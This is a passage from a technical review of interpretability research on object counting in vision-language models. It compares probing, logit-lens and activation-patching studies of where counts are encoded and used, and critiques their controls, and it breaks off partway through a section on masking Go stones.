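Alghisi and colleagues averaged the encoder's tokens for the CIVET images and found that a linear support vector machine could recover the count in most models. PaliGemma 2 was an exception, with the probe reaching only 51% on its encoder but up to 99% on activations from the language layers. Alghisi and colleagues infer that the language layers make the counts linearly separable when the encoder has not.

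This exception shows that averaging doesn't guarantee a high score in practice. One set of weights has to work for all 24 combinations of shape and colour in CIVET, each with its own vector $o$. The step from eight objects to nine may also be small compared with other variation in the average, and regularisation discourages the large weights that would amplify it. The 51% score is still far above the 11% expected from guessing.

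### Patches of the same object

To count objects that cover several patches, a network has to register which patches belong to the same object. Psychologists call the grouping of an object's features into a whole "object binding". *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) tested for it by training a probe to predict whether two patch vectors from a photograph came from the same object.

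An ordinary linear probe can't do this reliably. It gives each patch a score and adds the two scores together. For a patch from object A and a patch from object B, the sum lies exactly halfway between the sums for two A patches and two B patches. No threshold can then accept both matching pairs and reject the mixed one. Li and colleagues therefore used a quadratic probe, which multiplies features of one patch by features of the other:

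$$p(\text{same}) = \sigma\!\left(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + c\right).$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two patch vectors, $W_1$ and $W_2$ project them to fewer dimensions, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

| Encoder | Training | Best accuracy | Gain over always "different" |
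|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Images without labels | 90.2% | 17.6 points |
| Supervised ViT-L | Images with category labels | 84.2% | 11.6 points |
| CLIP ViT-L | Images with captions | 82.9% | 10.3 points |
| MAE ViT-L | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 3.7 points |

MAE scored low even though it is a vision transformer like the other three networks. If the quadratic probe could compute object boundaries itself from any reasonable features, MAE should have scored higher. CLIP is the most relevant of the four here because LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder.

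Li and colleagues also tested whether DINOv2 uses this information. Within each image, they shuffled the part of the patch vectors that the probe reads, moving it from one patch to another, then retrained a small network to outline individual objects. The overlap between the network's outlines and the correct ones fell from 35.14% to 28.19%, but they did not test counting.

Identical objects are harder to distinguish. In an image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 increasingly distinguished the individual cars, but later layers grouped the red cars together. This suggests that dots may be hard to count, since they are usually identical, but the result comes from a single test image and DINOv2 isn't a vision-language model.

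*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) found a similar weakness across two sets of photographs. A probe becomes less likely to link two patches of the same object as the distance between them grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the object's size. It therefore often fails to link patches at opposite ends of a large object. A weaker part of the signal doesn't fade with distance and follows the type of object, so the probe tends to link separate objects of the same type. Both patterns also appear in CLIP.

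Much of a binding probe's accuracy may therefore come from how close together and how similar two patches are. Neighbouring patches that look alike usually belong to the same object in a photograph, but often belong to different objects in a tight cluster of identical dots. A fair test for counting would compare pairs of patches at equal distances, with some pairs both in one large dot and others split between two small ones.

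Che and colleagues applied a binding probe to image tokens inside a vision-language model, using both SynDot and photographs. They outlined each object with automatic detection and segmentation tools, then scored each pair of tokens as

$$\text{Score}(x_i, x_j) = (W x_i)^\top (W x_j),$$

where $W$ reduces each token to 64 dimensions. They measured how often a pair from the same object scores higher than a pair from different objects, for which guessing gives 50%. Performance rose gradually through the early and middle layers and fell in the late ones.

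The dot images can contribute little to this result for Qwen2.5-VL, the study's main model, because each SynDot dot lies inside a single image token, so no two tokens belong to the same dot. Evidence of binding has to come from the photographs, where the objects are larger but also differ more in appearance and surroundings.

Che and colleagues' companion probe for number is more informative. They averaged only the tokens that contain objects. In the simple derivation, this average is $o$ whatever the number of objects, because the factor $N/L$ is gone. As expected, accuracy started low, even though the probe was nonlinear, and it rose sharply only in the middle of the language model. The low start fits the view that tokens in early layers mark the presence of objects but don't yet carry a total. However, the probe can't detect count information stored in background tokens, which later experiments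 examine.

### The pixel-baseline objection

Che and colleagues object that a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed the input, and they direct this objection at Alghisi and colleagues in particular. They give no measurements, but the brightness arithmetic above supports their objection for images like SynDot's.

The CIVET images are less straightforward, because they come in six colours on a black background. Consider four images of squares that use only two cells of the grid:

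- one yellow square in the left cell
- one yellow square in the right cell
- red squares in both cells
- green squares in both cells

Screens make yellow by adding red and green. If the colours are pure, averaging the two yellow images pixel by pixel gives the same picture as averaging the red image and the green one. A linear classifier's score for an averaged image is the average of its scores for the original images. To classify all four images correctly, it would have to score "one" above "two" for the average of the yellow images and "two" above "one" for the average of the red and green images, which is impossible because the two averages are identical.

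A linear probe on raw pixels must therefore make some errors if its data include all six colours. An encoder can avoid these errors because it is not linear. Mixing colours makes a set somewhat harder to solve from pixels alone, but a pixel probe might still score very well, so the objection has to be checked by measurement on each image set.

Four controls could help, but not all of them address the objection. The table shows how a probe that relied only on total area would perform on dots of fixed size.

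| Control | Procedure | Result if the probe relies on total area |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel baseline | Train the same kind of probe on raw pixels | Pixels score about as well as tokens |
| Shuffled labels | Assign the counts to images at random and retrain | Accuracy falls to chance |
| Unseen counts | Train on small numbers and test on larger ones | The probe still succeeds |
| Covariate reversal | Test on images where total area falls as number rises | Predictions come out in reverse order |

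Shuffling the labels breaks their link to area as well as to number, so a fall to chance can't show which of the two the probe was using. Shuffling can still detect memorised layouts, which are a risk in CIVET. A researcher could give every layout a random count, keep that label for all 24 versions of the layout, and split the versions between training and test images. A probe that scored above chance on the test images would be recognising layouts.

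Testing the probe on counts it wasn't trained on doesn't resolve the objection either, because the average keeps moving along the same line as objects are added. This test also requires a probe that outputs a number or a sum, since a probe with one category per count can't output a count outside its training range.

Comparing a probe on image tokens with one on raw pixels shows what the encoder adds. The right baseline for Pang and colleagues' probe is a classifier on single raw patches, with its decisions summed in the same way. For a probe on averaged tokens, the right baseline is a probe on the average raw patch. An encoder with random weights would be another good baseline, because even an untrained layer of filters can produce a signal that varies with the number of objects.

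Of the studies covered here that probe vision-language encoders for number, only the one by Pang and colleagues tests unseen counts. None of them reports a pixel baseline, shuffled labels or covariate reversal. The cross-condition tests described earlier used other kinds of network.

Fu and colleagues' images already allow a partial test of whether a probe relies on total area. A researcher could train the probe on the baseline condition and test it on the size-incongruent condition, where the total area always equals that of 100 baseline objects. If the probe relied on total area, it would output 100 for every image, including those with a single apple.

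## The count in the language layers

The vector at the last prompt token represents only the end of the prompt when it enters the first language layer. It is the same for every image, so no probe can recover the count from it. Attention later adds information about the image. To find where a count forms, researchers train a separate probe at each language layer and compare the scores.

The published probes don't all read the same tokens or predict the same thing, and their curves seem to contradict one another. In some curves, a probe succeeds from the first language layer almost to the last, while in others the count appears only halfway through or fades before the output. Le, Irawan and Vo (2026), in *Counting to Four is still a Chore for VLMs*, tested whether a small network could locate each object from the image tokens. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in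 Vision-Language Models*, looked for the count at the last prompt token, using altered pictures of familiar things, such as an ostrich with three legs. The table lists these two studies with five others.

| Study | Models | Tokens read | Probe | Images | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-32B | Each image token | Linear | 6 × 6 Go boards, 0–20 black stones | Whether the token holds a black stone |
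| Le and colleagues | Several, including Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL | All image tokens, as a grid | Small detection network | 3–12 plain shapes | Position and size of each object |
| Che and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average of the tokens that contain objects | Nonlinear | SynDot and photographs | True count |
| Fu and colleagues | Seven models | First token; average of the others | Linear | Coloured dots, twelve numbers from 1 to 100 | True count |
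| Alghisi and colleagues | Five models | Last image token, last prompt token, and averages | Linear | CIVET shapes, 1–9 | True count |
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | Two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models | Last prompt token | Four types | Plain shapes and photographs, 1–9 | True count or the model's answer |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B | Last prompt token | Nonlinear | Altered pictures, 1–9 | True count |

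### Object presence in the image tokens

Probe accuracy changes least across the language layers for the Go boards. Pang and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen3-VL-32B that is 99.37% accurate at the encoder's output and stays above 99% in each of the first 40 language layers. Accuracy then declines mildly over roughly the last 20. They conclude that the model effectively represents the number of stones through most of its depth.

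How strong this evidence is depends on whether 99% is the accuracy per board point, as the definition of their probe suggests, or per board. An accuracy of 99% per point would be less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "no black stone" would be right for 72% of points if all counts from 0 to 20 are equally common. If errors are independent, the share of boards without any is the accuracy raised to the power of 36:

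| Accuracy per point | Average errors per board | Boards without errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99.37% | 0.23 | 80% |
| 99% | 0.36 | 70% |
| 97% | 1.08 | 33% |
| 95% | 1.80 | 16% |

At 99% accuracy per point, a missed stone and a false detection occasionally cancel out, which adds one or two percentage points to the share of correct totals. Even 70% is far better than the model's own answers on boards with more than eight stones. A fall from 99% to 97% per point would halve the share of boards without errors, so even a "mild" decline could matter a great deal, although Pang and colleagues consider the late loss too small to explain the model's failure.

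If the 99.37% accuracy is per point, the probe's total should be off by about 0.2 stones on average, but the paper reports an average gap of less than 0.1. Either the accuracy refers to whole boards, or missed stones and false detections cancel out more often than chance would predict.

On both readings, the curve shows that marks for individual stones survive in the image tokens. This is not very surprising, because each language layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so a mark persists until later additions obscure it. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from several depths of the encoder directly into its first three language layers, which could reinforce the marks. The probe doesn't show where the model adds up the marks. The model may even do this after the prompt, because the researchers instructed it to write out row-by-row counts before its final answer.

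Le and colleagues found a much steeper loss. Their images show squares, triangles or circles in 32 arrangements that vary in object size, spacing and alignment with the encoder's patches. The researchers attached nearly identical detection networks to the encoder, the connector and the language model, and trained each to draw a box around every object. They scored the boxes by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed objects and false detections. The score was highest at the connector and fell by about half in the language model, from 0.554 to 0.282 in Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.705 to 0.372 in Qwen3-VL.

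They describe this as a loss of count-relevant evidence, but their test is stricter than counting requires. A box is correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. If a box of the right size is shifted sideways by a distance $x$ from an object of width $w$, this ratio is

$$\frac{w-x}{w+x},$$

which drops below one half when $x$ exceeds a third of the width. A detector that misplaced every box by slightly more than that would score zero, although the number of boxes would still be correct.

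The language layers of a Qwen3-VL model could therefore keep a distinct signal for each stone while losing the precise outlines of objects. Outlines matter when objects touch, because a network that can't separate two neighbours may count them as one. The detection scores are thus closer to a measure of individuation than of number. They come from only three places in the model, so they don't show whether the loss is gradual or sudden.

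### The total in averaged tokens

The remaining studies look for the total itself. Che and colleagues' probe reads the average of only the tokens that contain objects. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy rises sharply between layers 15 and 23 of the 28 language layers. By then, the image tokens evidently encode more than whether an object is present.

This doesn't mean that each object's token holds the total. Image tokens draw only on earlier positions, so the token of the first dot can't contain information about dots that come later in the sequence. The tokens might instead hold a running tally, with 1 at the first dot, 2 at the second and $N$ at the last. Their average would be

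$$\frac{1+2+\dots+N}{N} = \frac{N+1}{2},$$

from which a probe could easily recover $N$. Che and colleagues credit Hasani and colleagues with showing that counting information does accumulate along the tokens in this order. Training a probe on each dot's token separately, with its place in the sequence as the label, would test for a tally more directly.

Alghisi and colleagues compared the average of all image tokens with the last image token, the only one that can draw on the whole image. The average gave better results in the lower language layers, but the gap narrowed in higher layers, which suggests that the model gradually gathers information about the total into a single vector. But all objects in their images were the same size, so this vector may represent total area rather than number.

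With images of up to 100 dots, Fu and colleagues found that the count signal in averaged tokens kept strengthening through the language layers of the four stronger models but deteriorated rapidly towards the output in the weaker ones. They conclude that the difference in counting performance arises mainly in the language model.

The late divergence may partly result from poor counting. The weaker models tend to repeat a few answers, and as their late layers compute those answers, the activations may become more similar across images, which would give a probe less information to decode. The stronger models are also mostly newer and larger and have different encoders, so the comparison can't isolate the language model as the cause.

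Fu and colleagues also report that the count becomes less stable in the global token after the connector. Their formula uses the first token in the sequence as the global token. If they applied it unchanged in the language layers, this loss of stability is expected, because the first token can't draw on later tokens.

To examine the language models without images, they gave each one the sentence "The number is *n*" for every *n* from 1 to 100. They took the activations at layer 12 and found the direction along which these varied most. In the stronger models, the numbers lay along this direction in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.64 in the weaker ones. The stronger models' spacing was close to logarithmic, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 40 and 80.

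A model can have an orderly number line and still count poorly. InternVL3-1B had a rank correlation of 0.81 and a good logarithmic fit, but it was the worst of the seven models at counting objects. Qwen3-VL-8B, the best at counting, had a slightly lower correlation than LLaVA-OneVision, whose counting accuracy was 13 points lower.

### The count at the last prompt token

In all five models that Alghisi and colleagues probed, probe accuracy at the last prompt token rose with depth and was nearly perfect at the final layer. LLaVA-OneVision's own answers, which its output layer computes from the same vector, were about 30 points less accurate. The scores varied by less than one percentage point across the three rounds of testing, so sampling error can't explain the gap. If versions of the same layout appeared in both the training and test images, that might explain some of it.

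El-Shangiti and colleagues trained both ground-truth and output probes on this token. Besides the single-number and per-category linear probes, they used a nonlinear probe and a "circular" probe, which decodes the count as an angle in a plane. The per-category, nonlinear and circular probes all exceeded 80% F1, with nearly perfect scores for Qwen3-VL-8B on both tasks.

The ground-truth probes reached their plateau in earlier layers, while the output probes peaked near the end. El-Shangiti and colleagues infer that the model encodes the correct count well before it determines its answer. The late peak is weak evidence by itself, because the answer is almost a linear function of the final vector, so an output probe should do best there in any model. The early plateau is more informative because it shows that the correct count can be decoded from the last prompt token while the eventual answer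 is still hard to predict.

This comparison works best for models that make many mistakes. On shapes of one colour and one kind, Qwen3-VL-8B is right 91% of the time, so the two probes have the same label for nine images in ten.

The single-number probe did especially badly in later layers. It works only if the counts lie in order along one direction, whereas the output layer needs a separate direction for each number word. If the model's representation shifts from the first arrangement to the second, that would explain why this probe fails where the per-category probe still works.

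InternVL2-1B is an exception to the late peak. Its output probes stayed at about 60–65% F1 at every depth, while probes trained to detect wrong answers exceeded 90%. El-Shangiti and colleagues suggest that it is easier to predict whether the model will err than what it will output. But the model answers incorrectly on 70% to 76% of the synthetic images, so if F1 treats a wrong answer as the category to detect, always predicting an error would score between 83% and 87%.

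Pictures of familiar things can be altered so that the true count differs from the expected one. Zhou and colleagues analysed 197 pairs of normal and altered pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the altered ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the normal picture correctly, it gave the same answer for the altered one.

Their probes nevertheless recovered many of the true counts midway through the model. For images where the model gave the familiar count, they looked for an intermediate layer where the probe gave the true count a probability above 50%, considering only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out images. They found one in 49.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7B model. In later layers, the probe's output shifted increasingly towards the familiar count. Total area is unlikely to explain these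 results, because a third leg adds little to an ostrich's area. But the percentages may be somewhat too high, because searching many layers gives the probe several chances to pass the threshold.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how closely the count decoded by the probe was related to the model's answer. For each pair, they calculated how far the alteration moved the probe's scores and the model's scores towards the new count. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 language layers, the slope relating these changes was 0.123 for layers 12 to 23 and 0.876 for layers 24 to 35. Before layer 24, the alteration could change the decodable count with little effect on the answer.

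The same late rise appeared in the other two models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it began about 59% of the way through the model, around layer 17. That is within the range where Che and colleagues saw the count emerge in the same model's image tokens and where, in their patching experiments, the answer began to depend on the last prompt token.

### Projection onto number words

A probe can recover a count from a vector that bears no resemblance to a number word. To see when the count takes the form the model needs for its answer, Che and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. They took the vector $s^{l}$ at the last prompt token after layer $l$ and passed it directly to the output layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

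$$\text{scores}^{l} = U\,\text{norm}(s^{l}).$$

Here $U$ is the output layer's weight matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before that layer. The result is a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Unlike a probe, the logit lens requires no training, so it can't pick up accidental patterns in a training set. But it misses any count that the model stores in a form the output layer can't use.

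In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the correct number began to appear among the ten highest-scoring entries between layers 19 and 26, and was prominent from layer 23 onward. It ranked first only in layers 27 and 28, the last two.

The top-ten result is easy to overrate. The images contain one to ten dots, so a vector that favoured numerals in general, with no information about the image, would often place the correct one in the top ten. Checking whether the correct numeral ranks first is a better test, but at the final layer the projection is the model's answer, so its accuracy can't exceed the model's, which is 76% on SynDot.

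Che and colleagues then trained one linear conversion per layer to make the outputs of attention heads readable, and projected the output of individual heads. The table shows four of the heads that most affect the answer. The last two columns give the share of images for which the correct number ranked first and the share for which it ranked in the top ten.

| Layer and head | Attention on image tokens | Correct number first | Correct number in top ten |
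|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, head 10 | 94% | 3% | 13% |
| Layer 19, head 23 | 54% | 14% | 30% |
| Layer 26, head 26 | 3% | 55% | 83% |
| Layer 26, head 25 | 31% | 77% | 92% |

The head in layer 18 attends almost entirely to the image, but its output rarely resembles the correct number word. The heads in layer 26 produce recognisable numbers and attend less to the image. This is consistent with middle layers collecting information about quantity and later layers turning it into a word. However, a number word in a head's output isn't always a count. Another head in layer 26 produces "1" whenever the image contains any object.

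The logit lens results are consistent with the early plateau in El-Shangiti and colleagues' ground-truth probes, even though both methods read the last prompt token. A trained probe can detect a count as soon as the token's activations differ consistently between images with different counts, but the logit lens detects it only once those activations favour the right word as output.

### What remains in dispute

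Studies can find marks for stones from the first layer onward but a total only in the middle of a model because they are looking for different things. That doesn't explain why studies of the same token disagree about its final layers. Alghisi and colleagues recovered the true count almost perfectly from the last prompt token at the final layer, even though the models often answered wrongly. Zhou and colleagues probed the same position in models that gave the familiar count instead of the true one, and found that the late layers favoured the familiar count.

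The difference may come from the images. A grid of magenta circles has no expected number, so the model may still encode the true count when it answers wrongly. An ostrich strongly suggests two legs, and this expectation may overwrite the evidence from the picture. However, one probe is linear and the other is not, and the animal pictures vary far more than the grids. Running both kinds of probe on both image sets, with the same model, would show whether the true count disappears or becomes harder to find.

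Studies also disagree about weak models. LLaVA-Interleave is right on only 46% of the CIVET images, yet a probe can read the count almost perfectly from its last prompt token. In the weaker models that Fu and colleagues tested, the count signal deteriorates before the output. Three differences could explain this disagreement. Those models count even less accurately, their test images contain up to 100 dots instead of nine, and the probe reads an average over tokens. A count could fade from that average and still be present at the last prompt token. Probing that token in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3-1B, first with up to nine dots and then with up to 100, would distinguish between these explanations.

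## Decodable counts and causally used counts

If a probe can recover the count from an activation, the activation contains information about the count, but the model may not use it. Let $h(x)$ be the activation at one layer and position when the model processes image $x$, and let $y(x)$ be the number of objects in the image. The count is decodable from that activation if some probe $f$ gives $f(h(x)) = y(x)$ for most images it was not trained on.

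Let $A(x, h')$ be the model's answer to image $x$ when researchers replace $h(x)$ with another vector $h'$. The model causally uses count information at that layer and position if $A(x, h(x'))$ moves from $y(x)$ towards $y(x')$ for pairs of images that differ only in number. Activation patching tests for this. The method is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

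Decodability and causal use don't imply each other. The output layer reads only the last prompt token, so the image tokens leaving the final language layer could encode the count perfectly and still have no effect on the answer. Conversely, suppose each image token encodes only whether its own patch contains a dot. No probe could recover the total from a single dot's token, because that token is the same whether the image has three dots or five. But overwriting it with the vector of an empty patch would lower the model's count by one.

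### A vision transformer trained to count

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both mismatches between decodability and causal use in one network, a 12-layer vision transformer that has no language model and answers from its global token. They fine-tuned it on images of 1 to 10 black objects until it counted every training and test image correctly. Each object is either a square that fills one patch or a rectangle that fills three, so total area does not determine the count.

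Huang and Chang's main example is a pair of images. The network answers 2 for an image of a square and a rectangle, and 1 for an image with only the square, in the same place. Huang and Chang copied vectors from the network's run on one image into the same positions in its run on the other, one layer at a time, and measured how the scores for "2" and "1" changed.

| Vectors copied | From | Into | Change in answer | Layers where it works |
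|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Two objects | One object | 1 to 2 | Early |
| Empty patches where the rectangle was | One object | Two objects | 2 to 1 | Early |
| Square | Two objects | One object | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| Square | One object | Two objects | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| Global token | Two objects | One object | 1 to 2 | Final |
| Global token | One object | Two objects | 2 to 1 | Final |

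Only the results for the square are surprising. Both images contain the square, so copying its token neither adds nor removes an object. If the answer still changes, the square's token must contain information about the rest of the image by the middle layers.

Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to predict the count from single tokens. In the middle layers, where copying the square's token changes the answer, probes on object tokens were only weakly accurate. In the final layers, these probes were over 90% accurate, but patching the object tokens no longer had any effect. Probes on the global token were already over 90% accurate in the middle layers, though patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

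The two cases of a decodable but inert count probably have different causes. By the final layers, the network has finished copying information from the object tokens into the global token, so changes to the object tokens come too late. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still writing to the global token, which could undo the patch. The network might therefore use the count in the global token but also store a copy elsewhere. Patching the global token and the object tokens together would help test this. In general, a patch that has no effect doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the information.

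The evidence for a causal but poorly decodable count is less secure, because more training data might raise the probes' scores in the middle layers. The dataset has 1,000 images, of which 75% are for training. The probes read one token of each kind per image, so each kind provides only 750 training vectors, of 768 numbers each, for ten categories.

Experiments with more objects suggest that these tokens lack an exact total. Huang and Chang patched tokens from an image of a rectangle and three squares into an image of the rectangle alone. Copying the rectangle's tokens raised the answer from 1 to 2 in the seventh to ninth layers. Copying the tokens of the rectangle and one square raised it to 3 in the seventh and eighth layers. Copying those of the rectangle and any two squares never produced 4. Huang and Chang found similar patterns in 20 image pairs, all with the same trained network.

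### From image tokens to the last prompt token

Che and colleagues ran a patching experiment on 100 pairs of SynDot images, replacing one group of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's tokens at a time, such as the image tokens, the question or the last prompt token. Their overwrite rate is the share of answers that switch to the other image's count.

Replacing all the image tokens had a strong, steady effect before layer 15 of 28. From layer 15 on, that effect fell sharply, while the effect of replacing the last prompt token rose to a peak at layer 23. Che and colleagues conclude that the count moves from the image tokens to the last prompt token in layers 15 to 22. Replacing the question or the system prompt had almost no effect.

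The architecture guarantees part of this result. Causal influence must begin at the image tokens, because replacing all of them before the first language layer amounts to showing the model the other image. It must end at the last prompt token, because the model always computes the first token of its answer from there. The experiment itself shows where the transfer happens and that the count doesn't pass through the question tokens on the way.

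*Getting to the Point* (Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues, 2026) is a second study that supports this location. The researchers fine-tuned models to count one to nine shapes, then patched image tokens across 5,184 pairs of images and recorded how often the model kept its original answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, patches in early and middle layers nearly always changed the answer, and the effect disappeared around layers 18 to 22. When the model answered directly, the transition was gradual and depended on the number of objects. In a version trained to write down each object's coordinates first, the transition was sharper and occurred at about the same layer for every count. This measure is less strict than the overwrite rate because it includes any change of answer, even to a number that matches neither image.

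In both studies, total area rises with the number of objects, so the patches show only that later layers use something that varies with number.

InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same transfer as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the influence of the image tokens also declined, but it did not shift to the last prompt token. Che and colleagues suggest that this older model never fully developed that route, and that the count goes directly to the generated token. That is impossible if the number is the first generated token, because the model computes the first generated token from the last prompt token. LLaVA-1.5 may instead begin its reply with a space and compute the number from that space token.

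### Attention heads that affect the count

To find which components shift the count, Che and colleagues repeated the patching for each of the model's 784 attention heads, replacing one head's output at a time and measuring how the scores of the two candidate answers changed. They count 43 heads as important, using a threshold of 0.05. The three highest-scoring heads, at 0.72 to 0.80, are all in layer 26. The next highest are one head in layer 18 (0.52) and one in layer 16 (0.39).

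The published ranking doesn't fit the total of 43. The head in 20th place scores 0.054, so 23 more heads would have to score between 0.050 and 0.054. According to its caption, the ranking also uses scores from ablation, which removes a head's output, rather than from patching. The order of the top few heads is probably more reliable than the number of important heads.

Che and colleagues then sorted heads by how much attention they give to the image and by which words their outputs resemble:

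- **Visual grounding heads**, mostly in layer 1, attend to the objects, and their outputs resemble words for colour and shape.
- **Cross-modal routing heads**, mainly in layers 18 to 24, attend strongly to the image and pass on information about quantity.
- **Counting aggregation heads**, in late layers, attend less to the image, and their outputs often resemble the correct number.
- **Awareness heads** are two late heads: the one that produces "1" for any object, and one whose output resembles numbers mixed with words such as "unnecessary" for one dot and, for higher counts, Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible".

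The boundary between routing and aggregation is unclear. In the main text, routing heads must produce number words, but in the appendix they are described as not directly encoding numbers. Head 13 of layer 22 could belong to either group, since 54% of its attention goes to the image and its output most resembles the correct number in 48% of cases. The evidence for "difficulty awareness" is even weaker because it consists of decoded words, and no experiment tested how changing the difficulty signal affects the model's behavior.

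These heads aren't specific to counting either. Che and colleagues ranked the heads again for several tasks, this time by replacing each head's output with its average over a dataset. They report an overlap of more than 33% between the top 20 heads for counting and those for tasks that need reasoning. Their measure divides the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads across the two lists, so about half of the 20 are the same.

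### CountScope

Hasani and colleagues developed CountScope to find what number a particular token encodes. They write a short prompt with a placeholder item, in text or in an image, followed by a question about how many such items there are. They then copy the vectors of a token or image region from another input into the placeholder and record the probability the model assigns to each number. If the vectors of one apple in a list make the model answer 3, they encode the number 3 in a form the model can use.

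Like the logit lens, CountScope needs no training. Unlike a probe, it shows that the model's own later layers can turn the vectors into a number. But they do so in an artificial prompt where the placeholder is the only thing to count, and the model may not use the same vectors when it answers a question about the original image.

#### Objects and background

Hasani and colleagues used images of one to five shapes, each filling one patch, and copied either the object patches or the background patches. The table shows the average probability of the correct count.

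| Image size | Object patches | Background patches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patches | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 6 × 6 patches | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 10 × 10 patches | 0.42 | 0.61 |

In the larger images, background patches reveal the count better than object patches do. If each token marked only the contents of its own patch, a single background token could not produce this result, because its patch is empty. But a 10 × 10 image with five objects has 95 background patches, so their advantage may come from their number rather than from a stronger signal in each. Copying one patch of each kind would distinguish between these explanations. When Hasani and colleagues swapped four layers at a time, background patches had the stronger signal in early layers and object patches had it in later ones.

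#### A counter that advances with each item

Hasani and colleagues next copied items one by one in the order the model processes them, which for images is left to right and top to bottom. If the model keeps a running tally, each item should decode as its position in the sequence. The table gives the probability of that number.

| Position | List of identical words | Image of identical shapes | Photographs |
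|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.21 |

The tally is almost perfect in text and much less clear in images. The fourth shape is more likely to decode as 5 (0.49) than as 4, and the fourth object in a photograph is more likely to decode as 3 (0.53) than as 4. The comparison slightly favours text, because the question came before the list but after the image. Lists also have commas, which have no equivalent in images. Hasani and colleagues found that commas carry position information of their own. Overwriting every comma with the first one lowered the probability of the correct count by 0.75 in lists of identical words.

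An object's place in the sequence also depends on its location, since the fifth of five shapes is usually near the bottom. Some of the apparent tally in images could therefore reflect vertical position. Keeping one shape in a fixed place while varying the number of shapes before it would separate the effect of count from that of position.

#### Continued and maximum counts

Two further experiments test whether the model uses the tally. In the first, Hasani and colleagues copied the last $k$ items of one input, the donor, over the first $k$ items of another, the recipient. If each item adds one to the tally before it, the recipient's remaining items should continue from the donor's total. The answer should then be

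$$N_{\text{donor}} + N_{\text{recipient}} - k.$$

For example, copying the tokens for the last two of five items over those for the first two of four should change the answer from 4 to 7. If the tokens marked only the presence of objects, the answer would stay at 4.

In the second experiment, they copied the donor's last $k$ items over the recipient's last $k$. The answer should follow the largest tally left in the input:

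$$\max(N_{\text{donor}},\; N_{\text{recipient}} - k).$$

Copying the last of seven items over the last of four should produce 7. Copying the last of three items over the last of six should produce 5, because the fifth item still carries a 5.

The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-7B on text and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images. A complete switch to the predicted answer scores 1. Hasani and colleagues also used this scale for swapping image tokens. Images always come before the user's question, so the "task first" condition for images describes the task in the system prompt.

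| Experiment | $k$ | Text, task first | Images, task first | Text, task last | Images, task last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued count | 1 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Continued count | 2 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Continued count | 3 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Maximum count, smaller donor | 1 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Maximum count, smaller donor | 2 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
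| Maximum count, larger donor | 1 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Maximum count, larger donor | 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.87 |

The continued count is weaker for images than for text only when the task comes first and the patch covers two or three items. Images score higher than text when the task comes last, and they score higher throughout the maximum-count experiment. Images did worse than text when Hasani and colleagues added the average difference between two positions in the sequence to an item's vector. For shifts of one to four positions, the scores were 0.25 to 0.62 for images and 0.60 to 0.85 for text.

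The vision encoder may help explain the high maximum-count scores, because the last object's token can contain the donor's total before the language layers begin. But it can't fully explain them. If all the recipient's tokens already held its total, replacing the last object with one from a smaller donor would leave the answer at $N_{\text{recipient}}$. The high scores in that condition mean the answer usually fell by $k$ or to the donor's count, as a tally predicts.

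The image scores also seem inconsistent with the model's accuracy. In the supplement to the CVPR 2026 version, Hasani and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted only 31% to 44% of images of identical shapes correctly, depending on the prompt. After the maximum-count patches, it gave the predicted answer with an average probability of 0.64 to 0.86. A model that miscounts most unpatched images should not match predictions based on their true counts so closely. The patched images were probably easier or preselected. The accuracy figures may also be imprecise, because they are all multiples of 1/36, so the test could have used as few as 36 images.

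### Masking stones on Go boards

Pang and colleagues removed tokens instead of swapping them. They used their small Go model on boards with up to 49 black stones, all of which it counts correctly. On each board, they masked $k$ of the tokens that their probe had identified as black stones, excluding them from attention. If the model uses these tokens to count, its answer should fall by exactly $k$.

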